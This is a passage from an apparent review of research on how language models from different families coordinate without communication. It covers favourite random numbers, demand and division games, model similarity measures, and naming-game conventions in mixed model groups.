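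GPT-oss-120B did not play greedily even when the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff. It earned 27.3 points and its human partner earned 31.5, almost the same as before. Greater reasoning effort also made little difference. Averaged over both model sizes, the score as blue rose from 28.2 points at low effort to 29.0 at high.

Aharon and colleagues also tested the large Llama and Qwen models against the human moves. With no extra instructions, Llama and Qwen cooperated less than GPT-oss, which took slightly fewer discs for itself, and they scored marginally higher as a result. With the other prompts, GPT-oss scored higher than both. These results suggest that the families divide the discs between the players slightly differently, but the paper reports them only in charts, and models from different families never played each other.

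Even a small difference could lower scores in cross-play. In a hypothetical game on the board above, GPT-oss plays orange and follows distance, while a Llama model plays blue and claims the disc at (1, 7) as well as its own two. Both players lose 0.6 points on that disc, and their combined score drops from 12 to 7.8. Researchers may be able to get real figures without running new games. The models answered without seeing their partner's moves, so one family's answers could be paired with another's after the fact.

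### When asking for too much costs nothing

How much a player should demand depends on what happens when demands clash. Piche and colleagues used a repeated game called Split No-Comm, in which two models divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players know all the values. If they ask for more items than there are, the game scales their demands down in proportion. With q items and demands of a and b, the first player gets

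q × a / max(q, a + b).

Under this rule, asking for more never reduces a player's share. Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If the first player gets them all, the pair earns 100 points. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and together earn only 55 points.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on this game, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each player for its own points. Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players would, while Llama and Gemma models started badly. All three families eventually learned to play greedily, making the highest bid for every item, even those they valued less. Greedy pairs earned about 65% of the maximum.

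In this case, models from different families arrived at the same rule but would still make incompatible demands, because "ask for everything", unlike "ask for half", fails when both players follow it. The result does not show what these models would demand without the training, or in a game where incompatible demands leave both players with nothing.

### Hidden needs and equal splits

Models often asked for more than was available when they could not talk and did not know what their partners needed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two models buy resources from a shared pool to complete private projects. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool holds, neither earns anything that round. Without messages, this happened in 78% of rounds when their goals conflicted most and in 67% when the conflict was milder. It happened in 38.5% of rounds even when both models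 could have achieved their best result together.

In one scenario, for example, the pool holds 10 units of wood and 10 of stone. The first player's most profitable plan uses 10 wood and 2 stone, and the second player's uses 2 wood and 10 stone. Each plan leaves most of one resource for the other player, but if both players demand what their plans use, they ask for 12 units of each resource, more than the pool holds, and both get nothing.

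All the games without messages paired a model with a copy of itself, so differences between families cannot have caused these failures. When models could talk, pairs from different families often did better than copies of the same model. In the most competitive scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini asked for too much in 10.6% of rounds when paired with each other. When each was paired with a copy of itself, the rate was 30.0% for Claude and 22.7% for GPT-5 Mini. It is unknown whether mixed pairs would keep this advantage without messages.

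Even when they could exchange messages, the models sometimes asked for equal amounts although their needs differed. In 7.3% of rounds for Claude, 6.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 4.7% for GPT-5 Mini, equal requests led to a worse result than the pair could have reached.

The models seem to use these equal splits more as a shortcut than on principle. When the researchers showed Qwen and GPT-5 Mini each other's projects before the conversation, the rate of wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. A model committed to equality would have had less reason to stop splitting equally.

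### What models choose for other people

When models divide things between other people, they have nothing to gain or lose, so their choices show more clearly which principles they favour. Hosseini and Khanna use an example with three goods to illustrate how much those principles can differ. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, while person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Principle | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each |
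|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Third | First | 35 and 35 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | First | Second and third | 45 and 65 |
| Largest total | First and third | Second | 80 and 40 |
| No envy | First | Second | 45 and 40 |

The equal and envy-free divisions in the table leave one good unused. Models, like people, sometimes discard a good to avoid envy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave each person their favourite item and discarded the rest if necessary, which explains why it chose envy-free divisions more often than people did (51% of answers compared with 44%). But when the prompt did not ask for fairness, the models usually chose the division with the largest total.

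If a different model represented each person, both models could claim the third good. This would happen if person 1's model maximized the total and person 2's model maximized the worse-off person's result. If the models swapped places, neither would claim it.

However, Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models they tested divided goods differently when the prompt made the model one of the recipients, whereas people's answers did not change significantly. The divisions a model proposes for others are therefore a poor guide to what it would demand for itself.

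## Why do model families find different answers obvious?

Favourite numbers are a simple way to study what stands out to a language model. When someone asks for any number between 1 and 10, no answer is better than another, so a preference must come from the model's training or from how the question is asked.

### Favourite numbers

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked small open-weight models (at most 8 billion parameters) for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The prompt did not mention a partner, so the answers are defaults, like the free choices that Aharon and colleagues collected under "pick".

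Ansari calculated the probability of each answer directly instead of collecting thousands of replies. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of answering 17 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, a reply of 17 could also count as a reply of 1.

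After instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models strongly favoured 7 for the range 1–10, where it was the leading answer in 28 of 33 conditions. They disagreed much more for 1–20, where 14 led in 12 conditions and 13 in 8.

Each condition pairs one tuned model with one of two prompt formats. In one format the model began its own reply, and in the other Ansari began the reply with "Answer: ". Sixteen models appear in both formats and one in a single format, so the 33 conditions represent only 17 models, eight from Alibaba's Qwen family.

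The formula for the coordination index gives the chance that two different conditions share a leading answer. For 1–20 it is

(12×11 + 8×7 + 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 + 2×1) / (33×32) = 218/1,056 ≈ 21%.

| Range | Leading answers, with number of conditions | Chance that two conditions share one | If leading answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (30), 4 (2) | 83% | 20% |
| 1–10 | 7 (28), 5 (2) | 72% | 10% |
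| 1–20 | 14 (12), 13 (8), 15 (5), 12 (3), 7 (2), 17 (2) | 21% | 5% |
| 1–100 | 42 (13), 73 (6), 47 (2), 53 (2) | 18% | 1% |

These are not match rates, because a model may give its most common answer only some of the time. For the range 1–20, 17 was the most common answer in two conditions, with probabilities of only 13% and 21%.

An explanation of how people choose numbers helps explain why agreement falls so sharply when the range extends past 10. In 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reviewed four studies in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked to name a digit. They suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, so they rule out the ends, the middle, the even numbers and the multiples of 3. In the range 1–10, that leaves only 7. In the range 1–20, it leaves 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so two players who followed these rules and then chose at random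 would match one time in six.

The tuned models followed only some of these rules. They almost never chose either end of a range, but they did not avoid the middle. They clearly preferred odd numbers only for 1–100, and their most common favourite for 1–20 was an even number, 14. They also avoided multiples of 10, which is not part of the human explanation.

When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the tuned models avoided 1, 50 and 100, the usual human choices in the number game. A model that used its default number in that game would therefore be a poor partner for a person. However, the word "random" may discourage conspicuous answers, and Ansari did not test what the same models would choose if told to match. Aharon and colleagues found that other models habitually take the first option in a list, but that habit clearly does not extend to choosing the number 1.

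### Consistent models with different favourites

Instruction tuning made models far more consistent but didn't give them the same favourite. Ansari compared fifteen tuned models with their base versions, the text predictors that developers tuned to make them. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, several base versions came close to choosing evenly. The most even was OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which gave its favourite number with a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly even choice. All fifteen models became less even after tuning, some of them much less.

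Some models' probabilities are extreme enough to work out how often those models would match. The table shows results for the format in which "Answer: " was already written.

| Players | Usual answers for 1–30 | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B with itself | 17 and 17 | more than 99% |
| Gemma 3 1B with itself | 15 and 15 | more than 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B with Gemma 3 1B | 17 and 15 | less than 0.1% |
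| Gemma 3 4B with Qwen3-4B | 17 and 17 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 1B with Qwen3-1.7B | 15 and 15 | 99% |

The base versions of the two Gemma models would have matched each other about 3% of the time. Tuning made each model match itself almost every time, but made the two match each other even less often. It thus changed the main cause of their missed matches from dispersion to divergence.

Models from the same family were no more likely to agree than models from different families. If each of the fifteen tuned models counts once, 5 of the 32 pairs from the same developer (16%) share a leading answer for 1–30, compared with 22 of the 73 pairs from different developers (30%). With so few models, the difference may be due to chance.

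Size may matter more. Five of the six models with at least 4 billion parameters favoured 17, compared with two of the nine smaller ones. Ansari draws no conclusion about size, because models of different sizes also differ in data, design and training.

A base model's most common answer is a poor predictor of its tuned version's choice. Only three of the fifteen models kept the same leading answer for 1–30 after tuning. Qwen3-1.7B moved from 17 to 15, while the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less often than chance. For 1–10, however, 7 was already the leading answer in 11 of 16 base models, which suggests that the models learned to favour 7 from ordinary text and that tuning strengthened the preference.

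The comparison is good evidence that tuning causes the narrowing, since each tuned model began as its base version. The comparison is imperfect because base models need a different kind of prompt, here one with two worked examples. It also doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Ansari suspects that the tuning data carries human habits but did not test this, saying that no developer in the study publishes that data. In fact, the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face have released tuning data for OLMo 2 and SmolLM2, so researchers could look for the habits there.

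### Small changes that move the favourite

A model's most likely answer can change when the request changes slightly. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B answered 15 with a probability of 99% if its reply already began with "Answer: ", but its most likely answer was 12, at 81%, if it began the reply itself. Two copies of this model, one using each format, would match at most a fifth of the time.

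Qwen3-8B's answers differed between studies. In Ansari's tests, it chose 17 with a probability of at least 96% in both formats. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured 53% for 15 and 47% for 17, using different wording and letting the model write its own text before the number.

The language of the prompt also matters. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), Javier Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for numbers in three ranges, using seven languages, and Ansari notes that language affected the answers. Two copies of one model could therefore give different answers because one user writes in English and the other in Spanish. Ansari used only English prompts.

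Huang and Liu also looked inside the model for a single neuron, one of the many numbers the network computes at each step, that could shift the preference. In Qwen3-4B, they found one that suppressed the answer 17 when the range was 1–40. Setting it to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%, on wordings not used in the search. The same method raised the share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95% in two related models. Switching off any of a hundred random neurons with similar weights raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points.

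In another test, the researchers increased the neuron's activity in Qwen3-4B just before the model answered, and its answer changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with 1, and they had stopped interfering before the model processed that digit. The second digit changed because the earlier interference had altered the model's stored calculations.

These edits show that changing one neuron can change a choice in these models, but Huang and Liu leave open how training produced the preference. Their search found no single neuron that met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or GPT-oss-20B, and on one new prompt the edit to Qwen3-4B shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. Still, if such a small change can replace one strong favourite with another, two models could easily have different favourites without being very different overall.

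### Measuring how alike two models are

Models that process text in similar ways also tend to do better when they play together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* with 23 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. All 276 pairs, including each model with itself, played each game at least four times.

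To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same texts, including 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and recorded its internal activations at the last token of each one. Each layer of a model thus turns a text into a list of numbers. Take one layer, subtract the average list, and then compare every text with every other by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. This produces a table K, in which a high entry means that the layer treats two texts as alike. A layer of the other model produces a table L for the same texts. The similarity of the two layers, known as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

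CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and close to 0 if they have little in common. One model's lists can be longer than the other's, because both tables have one row and one column per text. The researchers then averaged the scores over every combination of a layer from one model and a layer from the other. Even a model compared with itself averages below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92.

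### Word guessing and divide-a-dollar

In the word-guessing game, one model picks a word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the other tries to guess it. The pair goes through the alphabet once. In one game, Falcon3-10B picked "Moon" and gave the hint "Night", and GPT-oss-20B guessed "Midnight". When GPT-oss played with itself, it picked "mystery", gave the hint "puzzle" and guessed correctly.

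The least similar pairs could expect about 9 correct guesses out of 26, and the most similar nearly 15. These figures come from a regression that allows for how well each model does with all its partners:

score = α + β × similarity + adjustment for model 1 + adjustment for model 2 + error.

A strong model therefore cannot make similarity look useful just by scoring well with every partner. Each letter was a separate round, and the guesser did not see earlier rounds, so the pairs could not learn from experience. The game tests whether two models associate the same words, although it is not fully tacit because of the hint.

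Divide-a-dollar is the Nash demand game with one dollar, played for five rounds. Over the same range of similarity, each player's expected total rose from about $1.52 to $1.87. An equal split in every round would have given each player $2.50, so the least similar pairs lost about 39% of the available money and the most similar about 25%. The totals don't separate losses from incompatible demands from money left unclaimed. The estimated effect of similarity was a little over half as large when the researchers measured similarity with maths problems or factual questions instead of Wikipedia passages.

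Similarity had a cost when variety was the aim. After brainstorming together, similar models produced fewer distinct stories, biographies, haiku and ideas about holidays.

When Potter and colleagues compared early, middle and late layers separately, similarity in the first third had the strongest association with the results. They suggest that sharing a basic sense of what words mean matters most. That would make sense for word guessing, where success depends on which words each model associates with a hint, but it's less clear why it would help two models divide a dollar.

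### Family, tokenizer and size

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models do well together merely because they come from the same family. They added four other facts about each pair to the regression: whether the models were identical, whether they belonged to one family, whether they used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and how much they differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of the scores in the four cooperation games. Identity, family and size difference also had significant effects, but sharing a tokenizer did not. The results also held after allowing for differences in general ability, measured by a standard knowledge test.

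This analysis pooled word guessing and divide-a-dollar with two other games, so it doesn't establish that similarity matters more than family when models divide money. The estimated effect, 0.060 standard deviations between the least and most similar pairs, is also hard to interpret because the four games have very different scoring.

The study shows a correlation, since nobody made two models more alike and then checked whether they played better. Shared training data, for example, could make two models internally similar and also lead them to choose the same words, without the similarity causing the matching choices. Potter and colleagues accept much of this, and describe similarity as a practical indicator of features of training that outsiders can't observe.

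### Why the gap between demands explains so little

Potter and colleagues also tested whether similar models earn more because they make similar demands. They added the difference between the two players' demands to the regression for divide-a-dollar. The difference had no significant effect, and model similarity mattered as much as before, so they concluded that similar behaviour does not explain the trend.

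That conclusion does not follow, because the difference between two demands does not determine whether they are compatible. The table gives four examples in cents.

| Demands | Difference | Sum | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 and 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 and 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Players who demand 75 and 25 cents split the whole dollar despite the large difference between their demands, but two players who each demand 60 cents earn nothing. A regression of earnings on that difference could easily find no effect, even though the demands completely determine the payoffs. In this game, similarity can affect earnings only by affecting what the players demand. A better test would use the sum of the demands, or whether that sum exceeded a dollar.

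In the same study's number game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and loses a point for every unit between that number and two-thirds of the average. If both choose 25, they lose about 17 points together, but if they choose 50 and 0, they lose 50. A wide gap increases their combined loss, and in this game the gap did predict the scores, while similarity no longer did.

Divide-a-dollar also stopped being a tacit game after the first round, because each model then saw the other's demand and stated reasons. In one example, Phi-3 Medium asked for 40 cents and Gemma 3 1B for 50, which left 10 cents unclaimed. Phi then raised its demand to 45 cents, but Gemma raised its own to 75, and both got nothing. Similar models may have started with more compatible demands, or they may have been better at following each other's explanations. The five-round totals can't separate these possibilities,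 but the first-round demands in the study's public dataset might.

### Is "family" the right unit?

Models from the same developer are not always similar. In the study by Potter and colleagues, pairs within a family were usually more similar than other pairs, but the least similar of all 276 pairs was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, which Google released together. The researchers don't explain this result. A few very large activations can dominate CKA, so the low score may exaggerate the difference. But in Ansari's study, Gemma 3 1B and 4B also had almost completely incompatible favourite numbers.

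*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared the reasoning that 25 models wrote during games to see whether models from the same developer were similar. Felipe Affonso turned about 41,500 of these texts into lists of numbers based on the words they used, then calculated a silhouette score. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when a model is closer to its own developer's models than to others. Across all developers it was 0.001, so the models did not clearly group by developer.

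Anthropic was the exception, with its models averaging 0.48. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, so they were typically closer to other developers' models than to each other. GPT-4o Mini, for example, was closer to Claude Haiku and Gemini models than to GPT-5 Nano. Without Anthropic, models from the same developer were no closer together than models from different ones. The method compares only vocabulary, so it shows that Anthropic's models explain their choices in similar words, such as "fairness", but not that they share focal points. Affonso suggests that this may be because Anthropic trains its models on written principles, but acknowledges that the data cannot identify the cause.

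Cooperation rates have the same pattern. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of how often a model cooperates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a calculation from the paper's average for each model, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only about 2% among the 14 from OpenAI and Google. The calculation is rough because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, but it suggests that most of the variation lies within families.

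Some of that variation comes from changes between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso presents these as opposite trends at the two companies, but other models in the same data do not fit. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, so the apparent drop at OpenAI may be due more to the small size of GPT-5 Mini and Nano than to their generation. At Google, the rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two Gemini models also played Cat and Dog differently.

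## Does repeated play bring the families together?

Two models that usually give different answers can learn to match if they play more than once and see each other's choices. Some mixed groups settle on one answer this way, but others stay split however often their members play. If models practise only within their own family, the families can end up further apart than they began.

### How the naming game works

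Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which a group has to settle on a name for something. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used these rules:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both agents learn what the other chose. Each gains 100 points if they matched and loses 50 if they did not.
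4. Each agent adds the meeting to its memory, which holds its last five meetings, and the program picks another pair.

Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, and the prompt doesn't mention the rest of the group. They make their first choice without knowing what anyone else has chosen, as in Cat and Dog, but after that each agent has a record of what others did.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes an older version of the game without language models. Every agent keeps a list of words, and a speaker picks one from its list. If the listener has that word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first, then pairs begin to agree, and finally the whole group settles on one word.

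A convention can form this way even without a focal point. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash choose among ten letters. In 2,000 trials with no history, the model chose the letters about equally often, so two copies would have matched about one time in ten. In the best condition, pairs matched 99.6% of the time by the end of the game.

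The agents mostly chose whichever letter their recent partners had chosen most often, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. If a share b of partners choose a letter, that letter earns on average

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50,

so the most common letter is the best choice. The rule needs some luck or a larger group to get started, though. If one of two players starts with 5 and the other with 7, and each then copies the other's last answer, they will swap numbers and miss again every time.

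Different families seem to respond similarly to the same history of play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed two other models 240 histories from the Gemini games. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This is encouraging for mixed groups, but two players in a real game have different histories, and the three models never played one another.

Pairs can also match often while the population as a whole stays split. Each agent in this experiment could meet only three neighbours. Where the neighbours formed tight clusters, pairs matched about 90% of the time, but several letters remained in use because each cluster had settled on its own letter.

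### Agreement that nobody had to learn

Agents may agree very quickly only because they all saw the same list. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models in groups of 24 copies, with ten names to choose from. Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest the test could detect one. In the five with detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings. The first pair had no history to learn from, so feedback can't explain its match.

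Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order. The five models now needed 75 to 129 meetings, but they still settled on the same name as before. The shared list order therefore explained much of the earlier speed, but the models also had a common bias toward that name. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as it had when the agents saw the names in the same order.

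The other naming games described here shuffled the options, so list order cannot account for their results.

### Practice within one family

Groups made up of copies of one model can settle on a word the model did not initially prefer. Flint and colleagues took eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) were to choose each word in a pair for every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes.

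Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's existing preference and sometimes created one where the model had been neutral. It could also overturn a preference. Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The word a group settled on also depended on the model. All four models started with nearly the same tendency to choose "her" or "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT or Llama agents settled on "his". Two agents with the same tendency would match at least half the time before any practice, but a GPT agent and a Phi agent that had practised in separate groups would usually choose different words.

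Larger groups make these outcomes more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often its groups settled on "African", and how often two separate groups would therefore settle on the same word.

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" | Two separate groups with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
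| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Large enough groups of copies of one model will settle on the same convention, even if the groups have never met. If two families lean in opposite directions, large enough groups from each are certain to settle on different conventions. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White").

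The winning word occasionally depends on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the same probabilities and placed the agents on networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". In groups of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone, "she" won every run, but when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs.

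### Whose convention wins in a mixed group

When models of different strengths share a group, the strongest model's label usually wins. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents play a naming game with three meaningless labels. At each meeting, one agent said a label and only the listener recorded it, in a memory that held up to 20 labels. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree.

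Each group combined three models from the same series, and each model's agents started with memories full of a different label. In one group, eight Claude Opus 5 agents started with "fmhja", eight Sonnet 5 agents with "hdsad" and eight Haiku 4.5 agents with "vokhg". The researchers tested seven series: Anthropic's Claude 5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. The models in each series differed in size, except the Gemini models, which differed in generation. In every series, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 games, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. When only two models took part, Opus 5's label beat Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 games, and GPT-5's beat GPT-5 mini's in 32 of 48.

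These results show which models lead within a series, because all the models in each group came from the same series. Only one test mixed series, using Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. These models are about the same size, though the two Qwen models come from the same developer. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, respectively. The shares add up to 100%, so these groups did reach agreement, but no model clearly led.

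Minegishi and colleagues suggest that one model dominates only when the models differ substantially in size, which they treat as a difference in capability. The results of the mixed test fit size better than capability. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B are close in size, and their labels won almost equally often, even though Gemma scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, and Qwen scores 69.0%.

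### Why larger models keep their label

The proposed explanation is that larger models repeat the majority of what they remember more consistently. Suppose there are two labels and one of them fills a share m of an agent's memory. Minegishi and colleagues model the probability that the agent says that label as

x = m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1),

where w is the model's "assertion strength". If w is zero, the agent says each label exactly as often as it remembers it. If w is positive, it says the majority label more often than that. With a memory that is 60% one label, the smallest Gemma 4 model would say that label 72% of the time and the largest 77%.

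| Series | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

As agents meet, each agent's memory fills with a mix of labels. A large model keeps using its original label as long as that label is in the majority, while a small model soon starts repeating the others. The large model's label therefore spreads faster than it fades. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that this comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, which tends to improve with model size.

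This consistency has a larger effect when agents have more memory. In groups of 24 Gemma 4 agents, the largest model's label won 42% of games when memories held 6 labels and 83% when they held 20.

The explanation has some gaps. The researchers estimated the strengths from the same games they were trying to explain, and for GPT, Claude and Gemini models their method could not distinguish the large model from the medium one. A large model also reinforces whichever label currently holds the majority in its memory, even if that label came from another model. The smallest model's label won 7% to 9% of games in the three series in the table, probably with the larger models reinforcing it once it had spread.

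An agent that never changes its answer is the extreme case of consistency. Passaro and colleagues found that, on a network with a few highly connected members, unchanging agents could overturn a settled convention when they made up a median of 16% of the group. When they held the best-connected positions, 3% was enough.

### Groups that stay split

Some mixed groups never agree, even when their members meet constantly. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) formed a group of ten agents: three Qwen2.5-32B, three Qwen2.5-7B, two Yi-1.5-6B (from 01.AI) and two TinyLlama-1.1B. The agents had 200 rounds to agree on one of ten meaningless labels. Each had a memory of three meetings and saw its partner's choices.

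In all three runs with random partners, the eight Qwen and TinyLlama agents ended on "sol" and the two Yi agents on "vel". The same happened in all six runs under two other rules, which deliberately paired agents that disagreed. With random partners, a Yi agent meets the other Yi agent one time in nine, so it failed to match its partner in the other eight. Its prompt included its rewards, but it still did not switch.

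Saab and Abdallah counted how often an agent that had just seen a different label adopted it in the next round. Yi agents adopted another family's label 1.5% to 3.0% of the time, and agents from other families adopted Yi's label 0.4% to 5.7% of the time. Each pairing rule produced about a thousand such opportunities in each direction.

Groups of ten Yi agents with random partners and some memory agreed in 17 of 18 runs. A group of Qwen and TinyLlama agents agreed in every run under the same three pairing rules. Yi had trouble coordinating when it was grouped with the larger Qwen models.

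A separate test suggests why. The researchers gave each model a history in which all three records had the same label, then checked whether the model ranked that label first. Every Qwen2.5 model did so in all 30 trials for each label. Yi did so in 15 of 30 trials for "sol" and 22 of 30 for "vel". TinyLlama always followed "sol" and never followed "vel". TinyLlama therefore left the group little chance of uniting on "vel", and Yi made uniting on "sol" less likely.

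### How the two findings fit together

The stronger model's label usually wins among models that follow the record. In the formula above, a memory filled with one label has m = 1, which gives x = 1 for any w, so every agent in the theory repeats that label. Yi often did not, so the theory does not cover it.

The two studies' results agree for the models they both tested. Saab and Abdallah gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5 histories in which one label appeared twice and another once. The 32B model ranked the majority label first in 87.5% of trials, the 14B model in 7.5% and the 7B model in 0.8%. Their assertion strengths follow the same order. The latest record influenced the smaller models more. Groups of 14B agents repeatedly reached agreement and then lost it, while groups of 32B agents nearly always kept it.

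A strong model can make a split more likely. Another group in the same study was identical to the split group except that it had three Qwen2-7B agents in place of the three Qwen2.5-32B agents. With the same memory and a rule that paired disagreeing agents, the group with the smaller models ended in agreement in all three runs, and the group with the 32B model in none. Perhaps the smaller Qwen models could switch to Yi's label while the 32B model kept its own, and a consistent leader doesn't help if neither side switches.

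Memory and contact between families also matter. None of Saab and Abdallah's 75 mixed-group runs without memory reached agreement. In another mixed group, agents were always paired with those whose preferences were most similar, and none of the 27 runs reached agreement, although every agent met someone in every round. But a lack of memory or contact doesn't explain why Yi stayed apart, because the split group had memory and frequent contact between families.

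Yi-1.5 and TinyLlama are small models from 2024, and each version of the split group had only three runs. Newer models probably follow a record more reliably, as the Gemma and Qwen models did in the one test that mixed them. But no experiment here mixed the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models in a single naming game.

Differences between families can also persist after discussion. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents debated test questions in mixed teams. In the final round, pairs from the same family had agreement scores of 0.77 to 0.80, while pairs from different families had scores of 0.68 to 0.72. The questions had correct answers, so the gap may reflect differences in knowledge more than a reluctance to follow others.

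### A division with no second round

Players in a one-off division are like players meeting for the first time in a naming game, because they have had no chance to learn. In the earlier invented example, one player follows contributions and claims 70 of 100 tokens, while the other splits equally and claims 50. These claims total more than 100, so in a single round the players get nothing. Over ten rounds, they could still collect 90% of the tokens if one side gave way after the first round.

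In repeated play, a player who demands 70 in every round may teach the other to ask for 30, much as a large model's label spreads through a group. In a single round, the same demand fails because the other player has no chance to learn.

Even with more rounds, players may also find it harder to give way in a division game than in the naming game. The player who drops from 50 to 30 gives up 20 tokens each time, while a player who adopts another label loses nothing.

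Practice with copies of itself would not prepare a model for this game. It could reinforce a demand that does not fit an unfamiliar model's play, just as GPT settled on "his" and Phi on "her" when they practiced separately.

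## Can an agent be made to fit a partner it does not know?

Two developers who have never discussed a game can still prepare their models for each other if they share a more general approach. They could have both models imitate the same group of people, avoid arbitrary choices, or accept more than one idea of a fair division. Researchers have tried all three, but the last only on small agents that learn by trial and error.

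### Imitating the same people

Aharon and colleagues added three kinds of advice to the multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. The saliency prompt recommended an option "entirely different from the others". The all-features prompt defined and ranked four cues, with a unique option first, followed by an extreme one, a central one and a uniqueness complement. The culture prompt placed the model in the city where the human players lived. For guessing and coordinating, it also described the partner as a person from that city instead of "another LLM", as in the basic prompt.

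The table gives the average normalised coordination index under "coordinate". People scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham.

| City | Family | Basic prompt | Saliency | All-features | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Llama | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | Llama | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.05 | 2.66 |
| Nottingham | Qwen | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 2.31 |

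Only the culture prompt raised all four scores. The drops in Nottingham may look worse than they are, because the models' tendency to choose the first option had inflated the basic prompt's scores, and a prompt that makes models compare the options weakens that tendency.

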